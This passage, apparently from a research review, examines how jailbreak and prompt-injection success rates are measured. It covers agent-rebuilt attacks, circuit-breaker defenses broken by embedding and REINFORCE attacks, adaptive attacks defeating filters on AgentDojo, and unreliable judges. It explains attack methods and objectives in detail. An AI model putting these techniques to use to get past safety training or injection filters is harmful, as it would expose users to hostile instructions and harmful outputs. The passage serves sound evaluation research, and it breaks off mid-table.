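Three language models rebuild each attack. The planner, Gemini 3 Pro, reads the whole paper, including the appendices, where authors often put their exact prompts. It writes a specification with the attack's steps, default settings, prompts and stopping rules. For 22 of the 30 attacks, the planner could also consult the original authors' code. The coder, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, turns the specification into a program and runs it on at least one request to check that it doesn't crash. The auditor, GPT-5.1 Codex, then compares the program with the specification line by line, without running it. If it finds a departure that would change the attack's behavior, the coder tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds. The process took 28 minutes per attack on average.

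An attack's success rate depends on the test requests, the target model, the judge and the protocol, so Fang and colleagues tried to match all four to each original paper. When a paper reported results for several target models, they chose the most recent GPT model.

The specification is a weak point in this design. The coder and the auditor are told not to read the paper, and the auditor must not object to code that matches the specification but differs from the paper. If the planner misreads the paper, the auditor can approve code that correctly implements the wrong attack, unless the official code reveals the mistake.

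An experiment on three of the attacks shows how much the planner matters. Fang and colleagues replaced each of the three models in turn with Kimi K2.5, an openly available model, and also tried leaving out the planner or the auditor.

| Set-up | GTA | ReNeLLM | PUZZLED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published ASR | 100% | 58.9% | 86.7% |
| Full system | 100% | 72.4% | 79.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 as planner | 46% | 54% | 82% |
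| Kimi K2.5 as coder | 98% | 64% | 84% |
| Kimi K2.5 as auditor | 98% | 66% | 78% |
| No planner | 94% | 58% | 72% |
| No auditor | 98% | 56% | 74% |

On GTA, the most complex of the three attacks, the weaker planner cut the success rate by more than half, and the auditor did not restore it. Omitting the planner worked much better than using the weaker one.

A higher success rate means a stronger attack, not necessarily a more faithful copy. Fang and colleagues treat the lower rates in the table as damage to the copies, but on ReNeLLM all five altered set-ups came closer to the published 58.9% than the full system did, and on PUZZLED two of them did. Fang and colleagues also ran each altered set-up only once per attack, so differences of a few points mean little.

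### Gaps in both directions

If $d_i$ is the ASR of copy $i$ minus the published ASR, the mean gap over the 30 attacks was

$$\frac{1}{30}\sum_{i=1}^{30} d_i = 0.26 \text{ percentage points}.$$

In a summary for general readers, Fang and colleagues describe the copies as "usually matching" the published rates. The mean gap is poor evidence for that, because errors in opposite directions cancel. One copy that is 20 points too strong and another 20 points too weak also have a mean gap of zero. The mean of $|d_i|$, which ignores direction, was about 5.9 points.

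Eighteen copies came within 5 points of the published rate, so "usually" is fair if that counts as a match. Six missed by more than 10 points:

| Attack | Published ASR | Copy's ASR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 88.0% | +20.0 |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 64.4% | +16.4 |
| JailExpert | 76.0% | 90.0% | +14.0 |
| ReNeLLM | 58.9% | 72.4% | +13.5 |
| SCP | 91.8% | 80.0% | −11.8 |
| ISA | 72.0% | 56.0% | −16.0 |

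For three other attacks (QueryAttack, RTS-Attack and TrojFill), the gap printed in *Jailbreak Foundry* does not equal the difference between the two rates beside it. The largest discrepancy is for TrojFill, whose printed shortfall is 6.3 points, while the rates differ by 9.5. The rates reproduce the published mean of 0.26, so the mistakes are probably in the printed gaps. Using the printed gaps would lower the mean absolute gap slightly, to 5.7.

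Some of the spread is probably due to chance. If two teams run the same correct attack, each on its own sample of 50 requests, and the true success rate is 80%, their results will differ by about 6 points on average. With 500 requests each, they will differ by about 2 points. In small tests, chance alone could produce many gaps of the size Fang and colleagues found.

Whatever their cause, gaps of this size can change a ranking. The SCP and QueryAttack papers both used requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, with GPT-4 as the target and the judge. SCP had the higher published success rate, 91.8% to 82.2%, but QueryAttack led among the copies, 84% to 80%. A researcher who used the copies as baselines would rank the attacks in the opposite order, although a 4-point lead could be noise.

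### What the official code adds

The best evidence on what causes the gaps comes from five attacks that Fang and colleagues rebuilt both with and without the official code, which the agents read but did not run. The mean ASR was 66.5% from the papers alone and 86.3% with the code, compared with a published mean of 77.0%.

| Attack | Published ASR | Gain from adding the code |
|---|---|---|
| GTA | 100% | 48.6 points |
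| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 34.8 points |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 10.1 points |
| EquaCode | 87.1% | 5.3 points |
| ABJ | 82.1% | 5.2 points |

(These gains average 20.8 points, while the two means differ by 19.8, so at least one of the figures is slightly off.)

Using the official code raised GTA's score by 48.6 percentage points, so the version built without it can have scored at most 51.4%. An evaluator who tested a model with GTA built from the paper alone would have thought the model about twice as robust as it was, even after careful work. The official code mostly supplied details missing from the papers, such as default settings, prompt formatting and rules for retrying. Simple attacks like EquaCode leave less room for such omissions. Its rebuilt program has 118 lines, compared with 1,385 for GTA.

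When a paper doesn't specify the number of retries, it is hard to say whether a wrong guess is a bug or a changed setting. The same is true of the chat template.

The code made the copies stronger, but it didn't bring them closer to the published rates on average. Copies of the five attacks built from the papers alone fell an average of 10.5 points short, and those built with the code overshot by 9.3. SATA-ELP already exceeded its published 48% without the code, at 54.3%, and the code raised it to 64.4%. Judging by the gains in the table, only GTA came closer to its published rate with the code.

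Part of the overshoot arises because Fang and colleagues chose the five attacks partly for how far their copies had beaten the published rates. But the copies may also differ from the originals. Fang and colleagues attribute much of SATA-MLM's 20-point gain to stronger retrying, which left fewer unusable or refused outputs. This change of settings makes the attack look stronger and the target weaker.

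Retries can greatly raise the measured success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat without any jailbreak. They drew 50 replies to each at a very high temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests, whereas an earlier study with one reply per request had reported 31%. The two studies used different judges, and many of the requests were fairly harmless, but most of the increase probably came from the extra attempts and the high temperature.

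The pattern is similar across all 30 attacks. The 8 copies built without official code averaged about 4.5 points below the published rates, and the 22 built with it averaged about 2 points above. The mean absolute gap was about 6.2 points for copies built with official code and 5.2 for those built without it. Eight attacks is a small group, and attacks with public code may differ from the rest in other ways.

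### Repairs in one direction

When a copy fell well short of the published rate, Fang and colleagues ran an extra repair pass. A coding agent listed differences from the reference code or specification that might explain the low rate, then changed the program. The researchers then tested the program again. Across the six attacks with the largest shortfalls, the mean shortfall fell from 16.2 to 7.6 points, and five of the six improved.

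ISA was the exception. The agent found that its core logic already matched the original, and Fang and colleagues suspect the remaining gap comes from details such as message formatting or the limit on reply length.

They conclude that implementation problems, not missing information in the papers, caused most of the shortfalls. This is plausible, but they didn't apply the same pass to a control group of copies that already matched. Those copies' rates might have risen just as much, which would mean the pass strengthens attacks in general instead of correcting errors. Retesting the six worst results would also produce some improvement by chance, since bad luck had probably lowered some of them.

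No copy went through a similar round of repairs for being too strong, which biases the whole set upward. The six largest shortfalls in the final results average about 10 points, so those results can't include the original versions, whose shortfalls averaged 16.2. By a rough estimate from the published figures, undoing the repairs would lower the six rates by an average of 8.6 points each and change the overall mean gap from +0.26 to about −1.5. That change is small compared with the spread of the individual gaps, but the mean is near zero partly because only one kind of error was corrected.

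If researchers repair a re-implemented attack because its ASR is too low and stop once the ASR is high enough, a close match with the published ASR no longer independently confirms either the re-implementation or the published number.

Comparing the code directly avoids this problem, and Fang and colleagues did so by hand for four attacks. They scored each copy against the official code on eight criteria, including control flow, prompts and settings, for a maximum of 16 points:

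| Attack | Score for fidelity | Gap in ASR |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 16 | +0.4 |
| TrojFill | 15 | −9.5 |
| ReNeLLM | 13 | +13.5 |
| ABJ | 12 | +4.9 |

TrojFill's code was almost identical to the original in these respects, yet its ASR was nearly 10 points lower. ABJ had the lowest score but a smaller gap. Four attacks are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a large gap doesn't necessarily mean bad code. Fang and colleagues think TrojFill's gap more likely came from differences in how the programs ran. The published rate could also have been wrong.

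### The published rate as a reference

A gap between a copy and a paper combines two errors. If $t$ is the attack's true success rate under the original conditions,

$$\text{copy} - \text{published} = (\text{copy} - t) - (\text{published} - t).$$

Suppose an attack's true success rate is 80% but the paper reports 90%. A perfect copy will score about 80% and appear 10 points too weak, which could lead someone to try to fix it, while a copy that allows too many retries might score 90% and appear correct.

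Published attack success rates can be wrong because judges are inconsistent. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four attacks, including PAIR and TAP, two of the 30 rebuilt attacks. They counted an attack as successful only if a judge model called it successful ten times in a row. This lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict, for example from 96% to 80% for PAIR. With the judge's temperature at zero, its verdicts no longer varied and the drop disappeared.

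The ten-verdict rule is too strict to support Monteuuis and colleagues' conclusion that single-verdict rates are inflated by this amount. A judge that recognises a real success 95% of the time has only about a 60% chance of doing so ten times in a row, so the rule also throws out many real successes. The tests do show that the judge's temperature can change an ASR considerably. Repeating an attack with a different random seed also changed the ASR, by up to 20 points in most set-ups. That is larger than nearly every gap between a rebuilt attack's ASR and the one in its paper, but each test used only ten requests, so one changed outcome moved the rate by 10 points.

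Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define ASR ambiguously and that the released code often leaves out the calculation, so anyone trying to match such a paper's protocol has to guess part of it.

Fang and colleagues also had to change some judges, using GPT-4o for at least three attacks whose original results had been judged by people. Those copies had gaps of −6.0, −4.2 and +2.0 points, which could come from the new judge, the new code or both.

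Most of the target models run on a company's servers, and the company can replace a model without changing its name. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security. In 53 of them, readers could not tell exactly which model version the researchers had used, and none of the 72 discussed the problem.

To measure the effect of model version, Evertz and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to extract a secret from each of several OpenAI models. The attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time on one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% on another. Two versions of GPT-4 differed by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. This is somewhat reassuring about *Jailbreak Foundry*, which mostly targeted GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but extracting a secret is a different task from obtaining harmful help.

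Judges can change in the same way. In another test, Evertz and colleagues asked different versions of GPT-4 to identify hateful posts. One version caught 82% and another 41%. Two papers that both name "GPT-4" as their judge may therefore count successes very differently.

### From one target to ten

After checking each copy on one target, Fang and colleagues ran all 30 against ten models, using AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge throughout. This removes the differences in requests and judges that make published rates hard to compare, but errors in the copies remain and may matter more on some models than on others.

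The average ASR was 9.1% on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and 29.5% on GPT-5.1. As in DEEPSEC, these averages hide the successful attacks. Half of the attacks never succeeded on GPT-OSS-120B, but one succeeded on 82% of requests. The strongest attack on GPT-5.1 succeeded on 94%. If the judge was right, robustness is at most 18% for GPT-OSS-120B and at most 6% for GPT-5.1.

Six attacks, including TAP, scored 0% on GPT-5.1. The TAP implementation works, since the same code reached 86% on GPT-4o. But Fang and colleagues ran each attack with the settings from its original paper, and the TAP paper dates from 2023. GPT-5.1 resists TAP with those settings, though tuning the attack to the newer model might raise its score.

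## Circuit breakers and eleven other language-model defenses, tested again

Attacks on circuit breakers, a defense from 2024, succeeded far more often when they were tuned to the target. Most of the originally published success rates were below 10%, but two of the later tests reached 100%.

### Disrupting a harmful answer from the inside

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse. If a jailbreak gets past the refusal, the model can still write the harmful answer. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to disrupt the writing itself. (Andy Zou was also the first author of the GCG paper.)

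Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Zou and colleagues retrained a copy of the model on two collections of text. On harmful texts $x_s$, the copy's representations should point in a different direction from the original's. On harmless texts $x_r$, they should stay the same. With $r_M$ for the original's representations and $r_C$ for the copy's, the training loss is

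$$L = c_s \max\left(0, \cos\left(r_M(x_s), r_C(x_s)\right)\right) + c_r \left\lVert r_M(x_r) - r_C(x_r) \right\rVert_2.$$

The cosine is 1 if the two representations point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. At 0, the first term has no further effect. The weight $c_s$ halves during training, while $c_r$ rises from almost zero to match it. Training took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one GPU. If the model later starts a harmful answer, its representations should shift away from their usual direction, and the text often becomes incoherent.

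Zou and colleagues tested the method on two open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using nine attacks and plain harmful requests. Average ASR fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3. They called the defense effective "even in the presence of powerful unseen attacks".

### An attack with no limit on its changes

One of the nine attacks worked on the model's input embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each token before processing it. GCG has to choose real tokens, which limits it to a fixed list of vectors. The embedding attack uses the same loss as GCG but adjusts the vectors directly, so they need not match any token. It can also move them any distance, whereas PGD on images is restricted by $\varepsilon$.

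Any suffix of real tokens is also a row of vectors. If $V$ is the set of vectors for real tokens, $d$ the length of each vector and $S$ the number of positions, then

$$\max_{A \in \mathbb{R}^{S \times d}} P(\text{success} \mid A) \;\ge\; \max_{A \in V^{S}} P(\text{success} \mid A).$$

The best embedding attack is thus at least as good as the best token suffix of the same length. It should also be easier to find, because the attacker can follow the gradient instead of jumping between tokens. Yet with circuit breakers, the attack succeeded on only 15.7% of requests to Mistral and 9.6% of requests to Llama-3.

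Near-total resistance to an attack like this is a warning sign that the attack may be faulty, though a weaker one than for images. An attacker who can change an image without limit can replace it, so no classifier can resist. Here the harmful request stays in place, and a model that had lost the ability to write harmful text would resist any input. The low success rates could have meant that 20 minutes of training had nearly removed that ability, or that the attack had searched badly.

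Two other results in the same paper suggested that the embedding attack's search was poor. PAIR succeeded on 23.3% of requests to the defended Mistral, more than the embedding attack did, although PAIR can only send text and read replies. (PAIR rewrites the whole request, so the inequality above doesn't strictly cover it.) The embedding attack also succeeded on only 80.4% of requests to the original Llama-3, without circuit breakers, and an attack with no limit on its changes should fail less often than that on an undefended model.

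### Repairing the attack and judging more responses

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made three changes to the embedding attack. They replaced the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into steps), started the search from different vectors, and had the judge evaluate up to 20 responses per request. They counted the attack as successful if any response was harmful.

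| Embedding attack | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama-3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| As Zou and colleagues ran it | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimizer and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Up to 20 responses judged as well | 100% | 100% |

The new optimizer and starting point added about 42 points on each model. The extra responses added another 43 points on Mistral and 48 on Llama-3, slightly more than half of the total increase. Adding the extra responses first might have split the increase differently, but the table has no result for the original attack with 20 responses.

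The middle row is the best measure of what was wrong with the original attack, because it changes the search but not the counting. The new search lowers the upper bound on robustness from about 84% to 43% on Mistral and from 90% to 48% on Llama-3. The problem seems to have been poor settings rather than a coding error. Zou and colleagues' description of the attack gives its loss but not its optimizer, step size or starting point, so readers couldn't have spotted the problem from the paper.

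As with GCG's discarded suffixes, judging 20 responses is fair if the attacker has the model's weights. But it is a different way of counting success, so the 100% is hard to compare with the earlier figures, including the 80.4% on the undefended Llama-3. Schwinn and Geisler report that their full attack also reached 100% on models without circuit breakers, so the test can't show whether the defense helps. The defense might still lower the success rate for an attacker who gets only one response.

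More responses also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. When Schwinn and Geisler checked the judge by hand, they found 1 false positive in 20 responses and 3 false negatives in 20. They also found that judges produce more false positives on circuit-breaker models than on other models. This is plausible because the defense lets an answer begin and then garbles it, and the opening may mislead a judge. If 1 success in 20 was false, the true rate would be about 95% instead of 100%. With a sample of only 20, the false share could be as high as 25%, which would still leave a success rate of 75%.

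Schwinn and Geisler add that their result may not carry over to ordinary jailbreaks. An attacker can only insert embeddings into a model that runs on their own hardware, so the attack mainly concerns models with openly available weights. Someone with the weights could more simply train the safety behavior out of the model. The embedding attack is therefore more useful for testing whether the model still has the harmful ability than for showing what most attackers would do.

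Zou and colleagues had already similarly called embedding access "an unrealistically strong threat model" for language models, although they also presented the attack as a stand-in for worst-case assumptions about the attacker. A weak version of the attack can't represent the worst case. Zou and colleagues seem to have cooperated with the new test, since Schwinn and Geisler thank them for their help. But the version of their paper published later in 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, still gave 15.7% and 9.6%.

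### Changing what GCG aims for

Other researchers attacked circuit breakers using only text. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* (2024), a blog post published a few days after the code, points out that the original attacks all tried to make the model begin with a similar agreeing phrase. The researchers tried other openings, and the fourth worked.

They tested this on a single request, and one reader objected in the comments that they had chosen and evaluated the opening on the same example. They replied that one case is informative if the question is how a defense does at its worst. One success does show that a jailbreak exists, but it gives no success rate. The same applies to a reported jailbreak of Cygnet, a more heavily defended version of Llama-3. Zou and colleagues reported an ASR of exactly 0% for Cygnet in nine of ten tests, but according to a comment on *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, someone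 jailbroke it within three hours.

The post raises another problem with the low rates. A model that refuses more borderline requests will show a lower ASR even if it is no harder to trick. On harmless prompts chosen because they look suspicious, the original Llama-3 refused 4% and the version with circuit breakers refused 38.5%. Zou and colleagues had found a much smaller rise on ordinary conversations, from 2.2% to 6.2%, and the post reports similar numbers from repeating that test. Both results can be right, because few ordinary prompts are borderline.

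A larger test of GCG's target came in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, whose first author, Simon Geisler, had also worked on the embedding re-test. Instead of aiming for one fixed agreeing phrase, the REINFORCE version looks for the input $x$ that makes harmful replies most likely, whatever their wording:

$$\max_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid x)}\left[h(y)\right],$$

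where $h(y)$ is a judge's rating of the reply $y$, from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful. The attack can't compute this average over all possible replies, so it estimates the gradient from a few of them:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(h(y_i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} h(y_j)\right)\nabla_x \log P(y_i \mid x).$$

The bracket subtracts the average rating of the other replies from each reply's rating. If four replies are rated 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first gets a weight of 0.8 and the others about −0.27 each. The attack then makes the first reply more likely and the others less likely. It uses up to four replies at a time: GCG's usual phrase, a random reply, the model's most probable reply and, once there is one, the most likely harmful reply found so far.

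The experiment kept GCG's original settings, so the comparison shows fairly cleanly what the new objective contributed. It covered 200 requests from HarmBench:

| Target | GCG with its usual phrase | GCG with the REINFORCE objective |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 86% | 95% |
| Llama-2-7B | 32% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 35% | 73% |
| Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 23% |

Zou and colleagues had reported a 2.5% success rate for GCG on the defended Llama-3, so the 2% here confirms their result. Both implementations of GCG were correct. The rate was low because the attack's objective didn't suit the defense.

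The old objective also distorted the comparison between the defended and undefended models. It produced about 48% as many successes as the new one on the original Llama-3, but only 9% as many on the defended version. As a result, circuit breakers seem to cut the success rate by 94% when tested with the old objective, compared with 68% with the new one, still a substantial effect against an attack of this size.

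The like-for-like change is from 2% to 23%. The abstract of the REINFORCE paper gives the improvement as 2% to 50%, but the 50% comes only from requests on which an attack on the undefended Llama-3 had already succeeded. For these, the attack also replaced GCG's usual phrase with the most harmful reply from the earlier attack. If these are the 73% of requests in the table, as seems likely, a 50% success rate on them means the attack succeeded on at least about 37% of all 200 requests.

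Part of the gain comes from choosing a better opening. With an existing method for picking openings that suit the target model, the ordinary objective reached 14% on the defended Llama-3, compared with 50% for REINFORCE. This fits the single case in *Breaking Circuit Breakers* and suggests that a different opening alone would not have been enough for most requests.

The REINFORCE attack used the same HarmBench judge to guide its search and to decide whether it had succeeded. An attack guided this way can exploit the judge's mistakes. The defended model also often produced stuttering text late in its replies, which may confuse a judge. The paper prints random examples and reports no systematic problem, but it gives no error rate.

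### Twelve defenses against adaptive attacks

The embedding attack needs the model's weights, and REINFORCE needs its gradients. Nasr and colleagues attacked circuit breakers without either. They had one language model write prompts, receive the defended model's replies and scores, and try again, while reinforcement learning updated the attacking model. The attack's success rate on HarmBench was 100%. The feedback scores depended partly on the probabilities that the defended model gave to harmful text. Many commercial services do not reveal these probabilities, so the attacker still had more information than an ordinary user.

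Of the twelve defenses in the study, only circuit breakers and RPO, which adds an optimized safety instruction to the prompt, were tested against jailbreaks. Attacks succeeded against RPO 96% to 98% of the time. The other ten defenses are meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content, such as an email, that the model reads while working for someone else. Although the user is the victim of prompt injection rather than the attacker, the measurement problem is the same.

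For eight of these ten defenses, Nasr and colleagues used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which the model can send emails and use other tools. AgentDojo comes with a fixed set of injected instructions, and a test that only replays these is called static. Their own attack used a language model to rewrite the injected text repeatedly, with up to 800 queries per case. The next table shows the results for seven of the defenses on Gemini 2.5 Pro, over 80 cases. The median includes only the cases where the attack succeeded.

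| Defense | Type | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR | Median queries to success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
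| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON | Hidden check | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

The prompting defenses mark untrusted text or repeat the user's request after it. Filters are separate classifiers that look for injected instructions. MELON runs the assistant a second time with a different request and flags a possible attack if the assistant takes the same action both times. The attack's success rate against MELON rose from 76% to 95% on another model, Llama-3.3-70B, when the attacker knew how the defense worked.

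The remaining three defenses did no better:

- Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had a reported ASR of 2% on AgentDojo, and the search raised it to 96%.
- StruQ, an earlier defense of the same type, failed in every case that Nasr and colleagues tested.
- Data Sentinel, which checks whether the model can still repeat a secret key, had reportedly missed almost no attacks. The new attack got past it every time and made the model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy. That is a measure of accuracy, so it can't be compared directly with the success rates above.

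The summary that most of the defenses started with a near-zero ASR describes the results in the original papers. In the table, however, five of the seven defenses had a static ASR between 15% and 28% on Gemini, so they barely worked even against old attacks. The 1% that Nasr and colleagues mention for the prompting defenses comes from running Spotlighting on top of Meta SecAlign, which is itself a defense.

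GPT-5 Mini is the clearest example of why static tests mislead. Without any defense, its ASR was 0% in the static test and 75% under the adaptive attack. The static test would therefore have made even a useless defense on this model look perfectly robust.

### Static tests or faulty code

Very little of this looks like re-implementation error. Nasr and colleagues blame earlier evaluations for replaying fixed collections of old prompts and for running general-purpose attacks such as GCG on a small budget without adapting them to the defense. They don't report bugs in the original papers' attack code. The old and new static results are close where they can be compared. Meta SecAlign's result was reported as 2% and came out at 5% in the new test, a difference of two or three cases out of 80. The earlier attack apparently ran as intended, but it was the wrong one to rely on.

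The study can't show exactly how much each cause contributed, because its attacks differ from the earlier ones in several ways at once. They adapt to the defense, make more queries, and often use more information about what the defended system does. The attack on the filters, for example, received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. But the static and adaptive columns use the same model and tasks, so a change in either can't explain a rise from 28% to 99%.

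Some of the changes in method favor a higher ASR. The Protect AI filter sometimes removed the information that the attacker was supposed to steal. Nasr and colleagues excluded those cases when they calculated the ASR against the filter, because it had mistaken the information for an attack, but a user might well count the theft as prevented.

They also left out defenses that fix the assistant's plan before it reads any untrusted text. Their attack would certainly have failed against these defenses in most of the chosen cases. They note that such defenses suit only some tasks and make the assistant less useful. But leaving them out means the twelve are not a fair sample of all defenses, and the results don't show that every defense against prompt injection fails.

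Nasr and colleagues say they checked all the attacks by hand because their own scores could also be misleading. In one run against StruQ, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which exploited a known habit of language models rather than a weakness in the defense.

### Why the new rates don't rank defenses

Nasr and colleagues warn that their numbers "are not necessarily comparable across defenses", since the attacks, benchmarks, models and measures vary among the twelve. For example, PIGuard's 71% comes from injected emails, while the 100% for circuit breakers comes from harmful requests.

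Even within the AgentDojo results, the ranking of defenses depends on the model. Spotlighting made almost no difference on Gemini, but on GPT-5 Mini it lowered the adaptive ASR from 75% to 47%, the lowest rate of any defense in the table. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defenses offer no improvement over an undefended model, which is too strong for the GPT-5 Mini result. A gap of 28 points on 80 cases is too large to be explained by the choice of cases, though the search also varies a good deal between runs. Nasr and colleagues expect that a bigger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well.

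A defense with a low ASR can also make the assistant less useful. A filter that blocked everything, for example, would have an ASR of 0%. PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but the assistant completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it.

The study's human contest gives another reason not to rank defenses by these rates. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 cases that the automated search had also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. But counting individual submissions gives very different results. In one task on Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1% of submissions worked without a defense and 0.4% worked against MELON. In another, on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% worked without a defense and 43.7% worked against Spotlighting. Spotlighting is unlikely to have made the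 model that much easier to attack. The contest rewarded people for shortening attacks that already worked, so many submissions were probably variations on an earlier success.

### How much effort an attacker should get

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break. In their view, a defense that a cluster of GPUs can break within a day offers no real security. They compare this to cryptography, where breaking a system should take more computation than anyone has.

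Many real attackers have far fewer resources, and a provider may notice and block someone who sends hundreds of suspicious requests. The reader who criticized *Breaking Circuit Breakers* argued for measuring how much extra work a defense makes for attackers. They would have called it a very strong result if circuit breakers made an attacker run GCG four times as often for each success.

The two views use different threat models. The definition of robustness takes a maximum over the set $A$ of permitted attacks, and a query limit shrinks that set. A defense that is worthless against unlimited queries can therefore still be useful when queries are limited. Readers need the query budget to know which case a success rate describes.

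The objection is weaker for the AgentDojo defenses, though, because the attack was allowed 800 queries but rarely needed that many. On Gemini, the median successful attack took 13 queries without a defense and between 14 and 46 with one, an increase of at most about three and a half times. These medians leave out failed attacks, so they somewhat understate the increase, especially for PIGuard. A more serious limitation is that someone who plants instructions in an email usually can't watch how the recipient's assistant reacts and try again, unless they can set up a copy of the same system.

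Researchers still don't agree on which attackers to include in tests of jailbreak defenses. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, call such tests "fragmented" and propose a common framework with several measures besides ASR, which they apply to 13 attacks and 5 defenses. Their attacker may use the model's weights to search for prompts, but may not retrain the model or write the beginning of its reply. They consider only attacks made through prompts, so their rules would apparently exclude the 100% from the embedding attack on circuit breakers but include the 23% from the REINFORCE version of GCG.

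## Eight jailbreaks under changed budgets and judges

Two researchers who agree on what an attacker may do, and who both run correct attack code, can still rank attacks in opposite orders. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues ran eight jailbreaks against three open models (Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using 50 requests from AdvBench. They judged the results in three ways:

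- *Keyword matching* counts a response as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list.
- *The classifier* is a small model that Huang and colleagues trained for Generation Exploitation. It gives each response a risk score, and a score above 0.5 counts as a success.
- *The strict judge* is the language model Qwen3-30B, following written instructions from StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark. It checks whether the response refuses, and rates how specific and convincing it is.

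Nguyen and colleagues did not aim to match the attacks' published scores, and some of their budgets were small. They ran GCG for 250 steps, half the original number, and gave PAIR three conversations of three attempts each, which limited it to 9 queries instead of 90. The table is therefore a better guide to the judges than to the attacks at full strength. Each rate covers 150 cases, with 50 requests on each of three models.

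| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting (the target rephrases the request) | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN (evolves readable prompts) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
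| In-context attack (examples of compliance) | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

The translation attack ranks first under keyword matching and last under the strict judge. It sends the request in Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani and translates the replies back into English. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 Vicuna replies that the classifier had scored and found that 31 only translated the request. The classifier counted 40 of the 50 as successes, so at least 21 of those successes were only translations.

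The judges differ in more than strictness, since the strict judge found 56 successes for DeepInception and the classifier found none. Without human labels for individual responses, there is no way to tell which count is more accurate.

The strict judge, Qwen3-30B, may also be biased. It gave persuasive prompts on Vicuna the highest possible score for all 50 requests. It had also written those prompts, and it was instructed to round up when unsure. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently checked its accuracy at this task.

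### The Scots Gaelic jailbreak

The translation attack had already proved hard to judge. Yong and colleagues reported in 2023 that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time, and printed the beginning of one harmful-looking answer. When Souly, Lu and colleagues tried to reproduce the result in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), the full answers they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They found much the same for several other jailbreaks with high published scores.

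They designed StrongREJECT to measure how useful an answer would be to an attacker:

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

Here, "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, as does a response that complies but contains nothing useful.

To test the rule, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 responses to 17 jailbreaks. On a scale from 0 to 1, string matching overstated the human scores by 0.484 on average, and StrongREJECT overstated them by 0.012. String matching also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the opposite order from the human raters, with a rank correlation of −0.394. Souly and colleagues suggest this happens because jailbreaks that get past a model's refusals often make it less capable. Counting non-refusals therefore gives high scores to attacks that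 get the model to comply but leave its answers useless.

The accuracy of StrongREJECT's instructions depends on how an evaluator uses them. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on a set of human-labeled responses and reports an F1 of 37.5%. F1 falls when a judge misses successful jailbreaks or counts failed ones as successes, and this judge found only about 26% of the real successes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) used the same instructions on the same data set and reports an F1 of 85.0%. Part of the gap may be due to Mu's choice of a judge model with its safety training removed, so that it would not refuse to grade harmful text.

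Nguyen and colleagues' strict judge may therefore miss real successes, which would make 2.7% too low for the translation attack. But the 31 replies that only translated the request suggest that 96% is much further from the true success rate.

### A 32-point lead becomes a 50-point deficit

Nguyen and colleagues then changed the budgets of two attacks on Vicuna and kept the strict judge:

| | Rewriting | DeepInception |
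|---|---|---|
| First test | 64% (five searches, up to 25 responses) | 32% (one response) |
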